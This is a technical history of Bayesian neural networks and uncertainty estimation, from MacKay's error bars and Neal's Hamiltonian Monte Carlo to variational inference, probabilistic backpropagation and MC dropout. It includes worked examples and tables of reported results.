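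One of MacKay's plots shows nine selected networks giving different predictions for cooling water in the test period, which he took as a sign that calculating the uncertainty is important. The networks were trained separately, so an error bar from any one of them, based on a Gaussian around a single optimum, would not have included this disagreement.

In the second part of the competition, entrants had to use the readings of four fixed sensors to predict the reading of a sensor that followed the sun. The organisers had cut the test set out of the same 300 days in small chunks. MacKay trained on a random third of the available examples and regretted it, because this left gaps in the training data that made his predictions needlessly poor on a small fraction of the test set. A few outliers caused most of his squared error, and the overall runner-up did better on this part. MacKay could have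 used the gaps to check, on real data with known answers, whether error bars widen where predictions go wrong, but he reports no such check.

In 1993, Thodberg applied MacKay's framework at the Danish Meat Research Institute to estimate the fat content of minced pork from the infrared light that passes through it. He reduced each spectrum's 100 channels to ten inputs and trained networks of several sizes from different starting weights. Networks with high evidence tended to have low test error. He combined twelve high-evidence networks, each with three hidden units, into a committee. Its error was 6 percent lower than its members' average and 21 percent lower than that of a conventional network trained with early stopping. He gave all twelve an equal vote because he did not trust the Gaussian approximation to determine the evidence accurately enough to rank them more finely.

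His error bars added the disagreement within the committee to MacKay's two terms:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}(x)=\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}+\sigma^2_{\text{weights}}(x)+\sigma^2_{\text{committee}}(x)$$

This partly corrects the weakness seen in the nine energy networks, because the last term reflects differences between separate optima. Thodberg plotted the three contributions along one of the ten inputs, over a range about twice as wide as the one containing 95 percent of the training data, with the other nine inputs fixed at zero. The inputs on that line were artificial and did not come from pork samples, so there was no measured fat content to compare with the error bars. The 21 percent improvement measures the accuracy of predictions on real meat and does not directly support the error bars at the edge of the plot.

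## Monte Carlo sampling and the first explanations, 1992 to 2005

MacKay's error bars depended on a Gaussian around a single optimum, and he did not trust that Gaussian for networks much larger than the one he plotted. Radford Neal, at the University of Toronto, dropped the assumption. His *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992) showed how to draw weight settings from the posterior itself, so that longer computer runs could get closer to the true predictive distribution. Researchers could then ask whether MacKay's error bars grew because of the model or because of his approximation. By 1995 a group at Aston University in Birmingham was working out why error bars should widen away from the data.

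### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Neal traces the sampling method to Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth, who introduced it in 1987 to simulate quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the force between them. They called it hybrid Monte Carlo. Neal later preferred "Hamiltonian Monte Carlo", which is more specific and keeps the abbreviation HMC.

An older procedure, the Metropolis algorithm, changes the weights at random by a small amount. It always keeps a change that makes the weights more probable and sometimes keeps one that makes them less probable. In the long run, the fraction of steps the chain spends in any region of weight space matches that region's posterior probability. This takes a very long time for a network, because successive random changes largely cancel out.

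HMC keeps the weights moving in one direction for longer by treating them as the position of a particle that rolls over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the potential energy $E(w)=-\log p(w\mid D)$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. For fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ this is MacKay's training objective plus a constant. The particle also has a momentum $p$, with one component for each weight, and its total energy is

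$$H(w,p)=E(w)+\tfrac12\lVert p\rVert^2$$

Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for a fixed number of short time steps of length $\varepsilon$. Each "leapfrog" step updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

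$$p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon p,\qquad p\leftarrow p-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(w)$$

3. Compare the total energy at the end with the total energy at the start. If it has not risen, keep the new weights. If it has risen by $\Delta H$, keep them with probability $e^{-\Delta H}$, and otherwise return to the old weights and count them once more.

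The user discards the early rounds, ignores the momenta and averages the predictions of the remaining weight settings. An exact simulation would leave $H$ unchanged, and the algorithm would accept every proposal. The leapfrog method keeps $H$ only approximately constant, and the third step exactly corrects the resulting bias. The algorithm accepts a proposal that raises $H$ by 0.1 90 percent of the time, but one that raises it by 3 only 5 percent of the time, so the step size has to be small enough to avoid frequent rejections.

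Suppose there is a single weight whose posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then $E=w^2/2$ and $\nabla E=w$. Starting from $w=1$ and $p=0.5$ with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the first half step lowers the momentum to 0.4, the weight moves to 1.08, and the second half step lowers the momentum to 0.292. The total energy rises from 0.6250 to 0.6258. Fifteen such steps move the weight to $-0.92$, on the other side of the distribution, with almost no change in energy. A random walk with steps of 0.2 would need about ninety steps to cover that distance.

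Backpropagation computes the same gradient $\nabla E$ in ordinary training, so a leapfrog step takes about as much computation as one training step on the full data set. Neal also tried a variant that skips the third step and replaces only a small part of the momentum at a time. Without its random component, this variant is ordinary training with momentum.

A chain can accept nearly every proposal while it stays around one optimum, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that it has covered the posterior. Missing the other optima is often harmless, because many of them compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a network of 16 such units has more than $10^{18}$ weight settings for every function it computes. The chain only needs to visit the optima that compute different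 functions, but if it misses some of those, it will underestimate the uncertainty.

### The robot arm again

In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal tested the method on MacKay's robot arm problem with a network of 16 hidden units and 200 training cases. One run consisted of 500 rounds of 1,000 leapfrog steps and took about four hours. Neal discarded the first 250 rounds because some quantities took a hundred or more to settle. He integrated over the noise level and sampled a scale factor for each of three groups of weights together with the weights themselves, whereas MacKay had fixed the noise level and the weight-decay constants at their best values.

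The averaged output of the last 250 networks had a squared error of 0.00559 on 200 test cases. Noise alone contributes about 0.005, so little further improvement was possible. The error was slightly lower than any Neal obtained with conventional training, even though he had helped some of the conventional networks by giving them weight-decay constants from his Bayesian runs.

Neal illustrated the uncertainty with a plot of the hand's true position and the outputs of 50 sampled networks for each input in a grid. The grid covered points both inside and outside the two regions that supplied the training data. The 50 outputs often overlap inside those regions and scatter outside them. MacKay's error bars had also grown outside the training data. Because Neal's sampling used neither a Gaussian posterior nor a linear approximation to the network, this growth is very unlikely to be an artefact of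 MacKay's method.

Although the plot includes the true positions, Neal does not report how often they fell within the spread of the sampled outputs. All of his test cases came from the same ranges as the training cases, so the error of 0.00559 measures accuracy inside the training region.

Barber and Bishop, in *Bayesian Model Comparison by Monte Carlo Chaining*, compared HMC with the Gaussian approximation, using MacKay's training data and 1,000 new test points. They wanted the evidence for networks of different sizes, which ordinary sampling doesn't supply. They started from the prior, whose normalising constant they knew, and increased the influence of the data in 18 stages until they reached the posterior. Samples from each stage give the ratio of its normalising constant to that of the next, and the product of the ratios gives the evidence. The computation took 48 hours for a network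 of 24 hidden units.

With the Gaussian approximation, the evidence was highest and the test error lowest at about 12 hidden units, and both became worse for larger networks. With HMC neither became worse, and a network of 64 hidden units had a test error only 1.11 times the theoretical minimum. Barber and Bishop conclude that the Gaussian approximation grows less accurate as networks grow, and in their results performance began to decline at a smaller size than the 19 units that MacKay had thought safe. Averaging may explain some of the difference in test error, however. The Gaussian errors are for individual optima, while HMC averages over many weight settings, which tends to improve accuracy whatever the shape of the posterior, as Thodberg's committee had shown. Barber and Bishop didn't examine the error bars, so their comparison doesn't establish which method represents uncertainty better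 outside the data.

### Tests on real data

Carl Edward Rasmussen, also at Toronto, took the method to five small regression problems in 1995: the prices of cars and houses, the performance of computer processors, the fuel consumption of cars and the response of a servo mechanism. Rasmussen, in *A Practical Monte Carlo Implementation of Bayesian Learning*, trained on subsets of between 10 and 256 examples and used the same settings throughout, so that a user would not have to tune anything. He compared five methods by their squared error, divided by the variance of the test targets:

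| Method | Geometric mean of normalised squared error |
|---|---|
| HMC | 0.283 |
| Gaussian process | 0.304 |
| Conventional networks, ensemble of ten | 0.339 |
| MacKay's evidence method, ensemble of up to 100 | 0.364 |
| MARS (regression with splines, no network) | 0.371 |

No method was best on every problem, but HMC was always close to the best and did especially well on the smallest training sets. MacKay's method did worse than conventional networks, even though Rasmussen averaged over the networks with the highest evidence. He thought the Gaussian approximation was poor because the posterior has many optima, and doubtful even around a single optimum when the network is large for the amount of data. He gave each HMC network at least as many weights as training examples, a setting in which he expected a Gaussian to do badly.

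Rasmussen's results are good evidence that accurate sampling improves predictions from little data, but he scored only the average prediction, so they provide no evidence about uncertainty. Replacing every sampled network with that average would have shrunk all the error bars to the noise level without changing the scores. The test cases were also just the other half of each data set, rather than cases chosen to differ from the training data.

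Husmeier, Penny and Roberts (1999), in *An empirical evaluation of Bayesian sampling with hybrid Monte Carlo*, tested the method extensively on a range of classification benchmarks, mainly to measure how sensitive it is to changes in the prior. This is a different question from whether its forecasts are calibrated or grow less certain away from the training data.

### Infinitely wide networks

Sampling accurately from the posterior helps only if the prior is sensible, and a prior on weights is hard to judge. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal worked out which functions such a prior favours and showed that the answer becomes simple when the network is very wide.

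Take a network with one input and one hidden layer of $m$ units, and leave out the output bias:

$$y(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\,h(u_jx+a_j)$$

Here $h$ is the activation function, $u_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming weight and bias of unit $j$, and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. The prior draws the incoming weights and biases independently for each unit, and it draws each $v_j$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\omega^2/m$. At any fixed $x$ the output is then a sum of $m$ independent terms with the same distribution. If $h$ is bounded, as tanh is, the terms have finite variance, and by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as $m$ grows. The same argument applies to the outputs at several inputs taken together, so the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero and its covariance function is

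$$C(x,x')=\omega^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(ux+a)\,h(ux'+a)\right]$$

where the average runs over the prior for one unit's incoming weight and bias.

The variance of the outgoing weights has to be divided by $m$, because otherwise adding units changes what the user assumes about the function. If each unit's output is either 1 or $-1$ and every $v_j$ has variance 1, the prior standard deviation of the network's output is 10 for a hundred units and 100 for ten thousand. With the division, it is 1 in both cases. Neal concluded that there is no statistical reason to keep a Bayesian neural network small. Barber and Bishop scaled their priors the same way, which fits their finding that larger networks did not overfit.

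In the limit, the activation function and the distribution of the incoming weights affect the prior only through $C$. Neal showed that different choices of the two can produce functions that are smooth, Brownian (jagged at every scale) or fractional Brownian. He also found non-Gaussian limits for outgoing weights with heavy-tailed priors.

The covariance function also settles how the prior links distant inputs, sometimes in ways that a user might not expect. Let $h$ be a threshold unit, which outputs 1 for positive sums and $-1$ for negative ones, let $u$ and $a$ have standard Gaussian priors, and set $\omega=1$. The average then has a closed form:

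$$C(x,x')=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+xx'}{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+x'^2)}}$$

The covariance between the outputs at $x=10$ and $x=100$ is 0.94, but between those at $x=10$ and $x=0$ it is only 0.06. Hardly any unit still switches sign far from the origin, so the functions become almost flat there.

### How one measurement lowers the error bar

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, set out in 1995 to prove what people had taken to be intuitively obvious: that training data reduce a large prior uncertainty nearby and leave it large elsewhere. They could prove it only for models that are linear in their weights,

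$$y(x)=\sum_{j}w_j\phi_j(x)$$

in which the basis functions $\phi_j$ are fixed in advance and training adjusts only the $w_j$. A network whose hidden units never change is a model of this kind. The posterior of such a model is exactly Gaussian, so MacKay's formula for the error bar is exact too.

The prior variance of the output at $x$ is $C(x,x)$. After a single measurement at $x_1$ with noise variance $1/\beta$, the epistemic variance is

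$$\sigma_w^2(x)=C(x,x)-\frac{C(x,x_1)^2}{C(x_1,x_1)+1/\beta}$$

At the measured input itself this becomes

$$\sigma_w^2(x_1)=\frac1\beta\cdot\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\beta\,C(x_1,x_1)$$

where $r$ is the ratio of prior variance to noise variance. Since $r/(1+r)$ is always below 1, the epistemic variance at a data point is always less than the noise variance. Away from $x_1$, the variance recovers as the covariance with $x_1$ falls, so the prior covariance function determines how wide the dip is. Where the covariance with every training input is zero, the variance stays at its prior value.

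If the prior and noise level are fixed, further measurements cannot increase the epistemic variance, because each one adds a matrix with no negative eigenvalues to the Hessian, whose inverse determines the variance. The curve for any single measurement is therefore an upper bound on the curve for the whole data set. But if a surprising measurement lowers the value of $\alpha$ obtained from the evidence framework, the error bars far from the data can grow. In a real network, a new measurement also shifts the most probable weights of the hidden units, which changes the gradient in MacKay's formula, so the bound may not hold.

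The formula guarantees that uncertainty returns to its prior value away from the data if the covariance falls with distance, but not every covariance does, and the prior value may be small. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01, the weights have prior variance 1 and there is one measurement, at $x=1$. A model with a single weight and a single basis function $\phi$ then has epistemic variance $0.0099\,\phi(x)^2$. For the line $y=wx$, this is 0.0099 at $x=1$ and 0.99 at $x=10$. For a Gaussian bump centred on the measurement, $\phi(x)=\exp(-(x-1)^2/2)$, it is 0.0099 at $x=1$ and nearly zero at $x=10$. The table adds two Gaussian processes with prior variance 1 everywhere, one with covariance $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$ and the other the infinitely wide network of threshold units.

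| Epistemic variance at $x$ | −1 | 0 | 1 (the datum) | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, $y=wx$ | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| One bump at $x=1$ | 0.0002 | 0.0036 | 0.0099 | nearly 0 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential covariance | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| Infinitely wide threshold network | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.0099 | 0.69 |

All four models have the same predictive variance at the datum, and all four follow Bayes' theorem exactly. Their variances differ elsewhere because their priors over functions differ. The line's value is certain at $x=0$ because it must pass through the origin. The bump's value is certain at $x=10$ because it can only be zero there. Only the squared-exponential process matches the intuition, with a variance that rises steadily in both directions from the datum. The wide threshold network has a higher variance at $-1$ than at 10, although 10 is much farther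 from the datum.

Moving the measurement to $x=10$ makes the last case more extreme. The epistemic variance of the threshold network is then 0.996 at $x=0$ but only 0.12 at $x=100$. The low variance at $x=100$ is justified if the true function flattens out, but if the function keeps rising, the prediction there will be badly wrong and its error bar much too small.

Williams and colleagues also warned against the common practice of giving every weight the same independent prior, whatever the basis functions. The covariance function then becomes an accidental result of choosing, say, Gaussian bumps or tanh units. They recommended choosing a covariance function first and then finding a weight prior that approximates it.

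As in MacKay's work on choosing where to measure, the epistemic variance does not depend on the measured values when the prior and noise level are fixed. The proofs therefore explain the shape of the error bars but do not show that they are calibrated, since a function that varies ten times as much as the prior allows would produce the same error bars.

### Error bars and the density of the data

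In a 1994 paper on novelty detection, Bishop conjectured that epistemic variance is related to the density of the training inputs. If the variance were inversely proportional to the density, ranking inputs by their error bars would be the same as ranking them by rarity, and a large error bar would warn that an input is unfamiliar.

The relation is easiest to derive for a model whose basis functions are separate bins, each constant inside its bin and zero outside. The measurements in one bin then carry no information about the others. If a bin has height 1 and contains $n$ measurements, the epistemic variance inside it is

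$$\sigma_w^2=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta n}\approx\frac{1}{\beta n}$$

which is the familiar variance of the mean of $n$ noisy values. The number $n$ is roughly the size of the data set $N$ times the input density $p(x)$ times the bin's volume $V$, so that

$$\sigma_w^2(x)\approx\frac{1}{\beta\,N\,p(x)\,V}$$

For overlapping basis functions, Williams and colleagues write the prediction at $x$ as a weighted average of the training targets. If the weights concentrate sharply around $x$, the same relation holds approximately, and $V$ becomes the volume over which the model averages.

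They checked the relation on inputs drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians. Three linear-in-weights models, built from Gaussian, sigmoid and polynomial basis functions, each had 16 basis functions and a bias and were given 1,000 data points. They also trained a neural network with two hidden units and seven weights on 200 noisy points from a sine curve. For all four models, the inverse of the epistemic variance closely followed the density of the inputs. A network with two inputs gave similar results. They tested no other networks with trainable hidden units, and the evidence that the relation holds for such networks is empirical.

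The relation holds only where data are plentiful, and there it has little practical importance because the variation in density hardly shows in the total error bar. Williams and colleagues prove that the average epistemic variance at the training inputs is $\gamma/N$ times the noise variance, where $\gamma$ is MacKay's number of well-determined parameters. With 17 weights and 1,000 points, the average is at most 1.7 percent of the noise variance, which widens the total error bar by less than 1 percent on average.

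Where data are sparse, the model averages over targets from a wide area, mostly from the nearest dense regions, and the approximation becomes inaccurate. In the bin model with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=100$, a bin with 100 measurements has an epistemic variance of about 0.0001 and a bin with 4 has 0.0025, 25 times as much, as the density relation requires. For an empty bin the relation gives an infinite variance, but the variance is actually the prior value, 1. The inputs that a novelty detector has to catch fall in such bins, so their error bars depend entirely on the prior. The 1995 result therefore explains why error bars vary with density inside the training region, but it gives no general justification for using them to detect inputs outside that region.

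Even a single measurement can make a region look well explored. In the same bin model, the total error bar including noise is 0.10 in a bin with 100 measurements and 0.14 in a bin with one. Williams and colleagues thought this implausible, because the noise level is estimated almost entirely from measurements in the dense region, and one isolated measurement is little evidence that the noise is equally low around it. They traced the problem to assuming constant noise, as MacKay and most others did, and were working on models in which the noise could vary with the input.

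### A popular model with shrinking error bars

A widely used method had the same fault as the bump in the table. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, proposed a Bayesian model that is linear in its weights and keeps only a few basis functions. Users commonly start with one Gaussian bump on each training input, and each weight gets its own weight-decay constant. Maximising the evidence drives many of these constants to infinity, which removes the corresponding bumps. The training inputs under the remaining bumps are the "relevance vectors".

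In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) pointed out that the predictions of such a model are most certain far from the training data. Every basis function is close to zero there, so the prediction goes to zero and the error bar shrinks to the noise level. This follows from the prior, which allows almost no signal in those regions, and data elsewhere cannot change it. Tipping himself had already noticed this property of the prior. It is odd to assume that the function happens to be flat wherever nobody has measured it.

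Basis functions that extend across the whole input space don't solve the problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried $\log(1+\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2)$, which grows without limit, but the error bars still failed to widen properly away from the data. This happens because a model with $M$ basis functions can produce only $M$ linearly independent functions, so knowing $M$ suitable values determines the whole function and leaves no uncertainty. In the simplest example, the line $y=wx$, the prior variance at $x=10$ is 100, but one measurement at $x=1$ reduces it to 0.99 because a single value fixes the only weight.

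A model built from Gaussian bumps can still return to its prior uncertainty away from the data. This happens when infinitely many bumps are evenly spaced over the entire input space, not just over the training data, because the model then becomes a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential covariance. The table's second row shows the model with one bump, on the datum, and the third row shows, apart from a change of width, the model with bumps everywhere.

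As a remedy, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela added one more basis function at prediction time, centred on the test input. They could not set its prior variance by maximising the evidence. Far from the training data, the new basis function does not improve the fit, so maximisation would often remove it and bring back the narrow error bars. They instead set the variance by hand to that of the observed targets, in effect assuming that the modelled function may vary as much elsewhere as it does in the data.

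They tested the original model, the repaired one and a Gaussian process on house prices in Boston, with 13 inputs, and on a simulated robot arm with 8 joints. Unlike Rasmussen's study of 1995, this one scored the predictive distributions as well as the average predictions:

| | Relevance vector machine | Repaired version | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices: squared error | 0.138 | 0.135 | 0.092 |
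| House prices: negative log-likelihood | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.219 |
| Robot arm: squared error | 0.0043 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 |
| Robot arm: negative log-likelihood | −1.216 | −1.330 | −1.745 |

On the house prices, the repair made no significant difference to the squared error but significantly improved the log-likelihood. If the error bars were constant and correctly sized, a fall in squared error from 0.138 to 0.135 would lower the negative log-likelihood by only about 0.01. It actually fell by 0.06, so most of the improvement must come from better error bars. The Gaussian process beat the original model by 0.25 in log-likelihood, and by the same rough calculation about 0.20 of that comes from better accuracy. On both problems the test cases were held out from the same data set as the training cases, and only the plots of one-dimensional examples show the error bars far from the data.

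That study did not cover networks with trainable hidden units, but MacKay's approximation turns such a network into a model of the same finite kind, with the entries of the gradient $g(x)$ as its basis functions. MacKay's robot arm network has 97 weights, so if the gradient stayed fixed, 97 exact and well-chosen target values would remove all epistemic uncertainty at every input. The network's error bars stay above the noise level far from the data because its tanh units level off at nonzero values, so uncertainty about their outgoing weights still affects the output. If the hidden units were Gaussian bumps, only the uncertainty about the output bias would remain far from the data.

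## Approximations for larger networks and how they were first tested, 2011 to 2017

MacKay's robot arm network had 97 weights. By 2015 researchers at Google DeepMind were training Bayesian networks with 2.4 million weights. The Hessian of such a network has almost six trillion entries, which need 23 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{19}$ operations. Keeping only the diagonal greatly reduces the computation but removes most of the growth in the error bars, as the two-weight example showed.

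Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) was hard to scale because every leapfrog step requires the gradient over the whole training set. Neal's run on the robot arm took 500,000 steps, which was practical with 200 training cases. Training the DeepMind network took about 600 passes through 50,000 images, so a run as long as Neal's would have needed about 800 times as many passes. Ordinary training saves time by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples, but in HMC the errors in these estimates change the particle's energy, and the acceptance step still requires the energy for all the data.

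### Independent Gaussian weights

To use variational inference, one chooses a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q-\log p]$, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)]}_{F(q)}+\log p(D)$$

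The last term is the integral that nobody can compute, but it doesn't depend on $q$, so a program can ignore it and minimise $F$. The first term of $F$ penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior, and the second for fitting the data badly.

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, arrived at this objective in 1993 by way of data compression. A sender transmits a trained network and its errors to a receiver who has the inputs and wants the targets. The less precisely the sender has to specify a weight, the cheaper it is to send. They gave each weight its own independent Gaussian, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, an assumption now known as the mean-field approximation. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, one weight contributes

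$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s^2}-\frac12$$

to the first term of $F$. If $s=1$ and $\mu_i=0$, a weight costs 1.8 nats at $\sigma_i=0.1$ and 4.1 nats at $\sigma_i=0.01$. The $\mu_i^2$ in the formula is ordinary weight decay. Hinton and van Camp could compute the second term of $F$ exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs.

In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves removed this restriction by estimating the second term from random draws of the weights. He trained a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights, and its error rate on phonemes (the sounds that make up words) fell from 27.1 percent with ordinary training to 23.8 percent. But Graves mainly wanted to prevent overfitting, and he found that using only the most probable weights at test time worked well. This discards the uncertainty estimated in training.

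Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, kept the random weights at test time. Their algorithm, "Bayes by Backprop", also replaced an approximation in Graves's gradients with an unbiased estimate. One update has four steps:

1. Draw a number $\varepsilon_i$ for each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set $w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\sigma_i=\log(1+e^{\rho_i})$ so that it stays positive.
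3. Compute the gradient of $\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$ by backpropagation, using a small batch of data for the last term and that batch's share of the first two.
4. Move every $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$ a small step against the gradient.

The network stores two numbers per weight instead of one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the largest network misclassified 1.32 percent of test images, compared with 1.88 percent for ordinary training. The improvement required a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian. With a plain Gaussian prior, the error was 2.04 percent, worse than ordinary training.

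Those figures measure accuracy. To illustrate uncertainty, Blundell and colleagues plotted the predictions of a network fitted to noisy points from a wavy curve. Its predictive band widened where there were no points, while the band of an ordinary network shrank to almost nothing. They also had a network decide which mushrooms to eat, with a reward of 5 for an edible one and an average loss of 15 for a poisonous one. The Bayesian network explored from the start and soon made almost perfect choices, whereas a network that always took the option it rated best ate nothing for about 1,000 steps. The uncertainty was useful for exploration, but neither test checked whether predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies.

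A widening error band is also weaker evidence than it looks that a method captures uncertainty away from the data. When the posterior is Gaussian, the best approximation by independent Gaussians has variances equal to one over the diagonal entries of the Hessian. In the two-weight model, with its hundred measurements at $x=1$, variational inference therefore gives the same error bars as the diagonal Hessian, which are no larger at $x=0$ and $x=-1$ than at the data. At $x=10$ the error bar reaches 1.0, but the correct value is 6.4. The error bar grows with distance from the origin because the input multiplies an uncertain weight. A plot that extends far beyond the data on both sides will show a widening band even if the method understates the uncertainty closer to the data. Later proofs established limits on the uncertainty that independent weights can represent in a gap between two clusters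 of data.

### Probabilistic backpropagation

Random draws make the gradients noisy, and Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, blamed this noise for poor results with Graves's method. They kept the independent Gaussian weights but passed means and variances through the network instead of random values. If a unit receives inputs with means $m_j$ and variances $v_j$ through weights with means $M_j$ and variances $V_j$, then, apart from a constant scale, its weighted sum has

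$$\text{mean}=\sum_j M_jm_j,\qquad \text{variance}=\sum_j\left(M_j^2v_j+V_jm_j^2+V_jv_j\right)$$

The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Formulas give the mean and variance of that output, and the algorithm treats it as Gaussian again in the next layer. At the top it obtains $Z$, the probability density of the observed target under its current beliefs. Backpropagation then supplies the derivatives of $\log Z$. For a weight with mean $m$ and variance $v$, let $a$ be the derivative with respect to $m$ and $b$ the derivative with respect to $v$. The mean and variance then change by the rule

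$$m\leftarrow m+av,\qquad v\leftarrow v+(2b-a^2)\,v^2$$

Suppose the output is a single weight with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and the observed target is 2. Then $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, so the new mean is 1 and the new variance is 0.5, which exactly match the values from Bayes' theorem.

With more than one weight the rule is no longer exact, because the algorithm discards the correlations between weights after every example. After one pass through the hundred measurements of the two-weight model, with the noise level fixed, the error bar at $x=-1$ is 0.14, the same as with variational inference. Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledge that repeated passes can make the variances too small, because the algorithm counts every example as new data on each pass. They made 40 passes in their experiments. In the two-weight model, 40 passes reduce the error bar at $x=1$ from 0.14 to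 0.02, although the correct value is 0.10.

One of their tests used 20 noisy points from the curve $y=x^3$, with $x$ between $-4$ and 4. Their method's predictive band was much closer to the band from 30,000 HMC samples than the band from Graves's method was. Using HMC as a reference improved on earlier plots because it separates approximation errors from properties of the model.

They also tested the error bars by using them to choose training data, as MacKay had proposed. Each run began with 20 examples and added nine more, chosen either at random or where the predictive variance was highest. On Boston house prices, choosing by variance rather than at random lowered the final test error from 6.72 to 5.48 with probabilistic backpropagation and from 5.75 to 5.16 with HMC. With a Laplace approximation using a diagonal Hessian, the error barely fell, from 9.60 to 9.45. So the error bars ranked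 inputs usefully, but the ranking doesn't measure calibration. Even HMC did worse with chosen data than with random data on one problem, predicting the strength of concrete (11.48 against 10.56).

### Dropout at test time

Many practitioners were already adding noise to their networks to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off each unit with a fixed probability, at random and anew for every training example. At test time, users normally switch everything on and scale down the weights. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on, running the same input through the network $T$ times and using the spread of the outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ as the uncertainty:

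$$\operatorname{Var}(t\mid x)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i^2-\left(\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\right)^2$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the noise variance. Anyone with a network trained by dropout could compute this without retraining, which largely explains the method's popularity.

The Bayesian argument starts from a distribution $q$ in which all the outgoing weights of a unit are either at their trained values or jointly zero. Gal and Ghahramani insert this $q$ into the variational objective $F$. One random draw per example turns the second term into the usual training error with dropout, and the divergence from the prior becomes approximately weight decay. For $N$ examples, weight decay $\lambda$ and a probability $p$ of keeping a unit, the two objectives match if

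$$\tau=\frac{p\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}$$

where $\ell$ is a length-scale that fixes the width of the prior. They describe the model behind this prior as a deep Gaussian process, several Gaussian processes stacked in layers.

In one experiment, Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated the carbon dioxide record from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. None of their models continued the seasonal cycle, and the dropout network predicted a nonsensical value far beyond the data. With ReLUs, its uncertainty band widened steadily with distance from the data. With tanh units, the band stayed bounded and was so narrow that they magnified it for the plot. The choice of hidden unit therefore determined whether uncertainty grew, as the choice of covariance function had in the work of the 1990s. In a second experiment, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps, and a network trained on MNIST classified it as a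 1, then a 5 and then a 7. Around the change from 1 to 5, the class probabilities from 100 passes scattered over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Each experiment is a single illustration, and neither measured how often the bands contained the truth.

### Osband's objection

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that a fixed dropout rate produces a spread of predictions that does not shrink as data accumulate. Epistemic uncertainty should approach zero as the amount of data grows without limit, so a spread that stays the same size cannot represent it.

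In a small example, 100 identical hidden units each pass on the input $x$, the true rule is $y=3x$, and all measurements are taken at $x=1$ with noise variance 1. Dropout switches off each unit with probability 0.1. Training settles on outgoing weights of about 0.033, which gives the outputs at $x=1$ a standard deviation of 0.10, regardless of the number of measurements $N$. The posterior for the slope has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.10 for a hundred measurements and 0.001 for a million, so dropout matches it at $N=100$ only by coincidence.

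In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) similarly observed that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so a network with an untuned dropout rate looks more like an ensemble than a Bayesian model. Defenders of dropout can reply that the rate need not be fixed. In the example, a rate of 0.11 percent gives the correct spread for 10,000 measurements, and a user could look for that rate with a validation set. A "concrete" variant of dropout, which Gašić (2017) included in a benchmark for dialogue systems, replaces the on-off switches with smooth approximations so that gradient descent can learn the rate. Gal and Ghahramani also noticed that networks trained with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty, so the weights may partly compensate for the rate.

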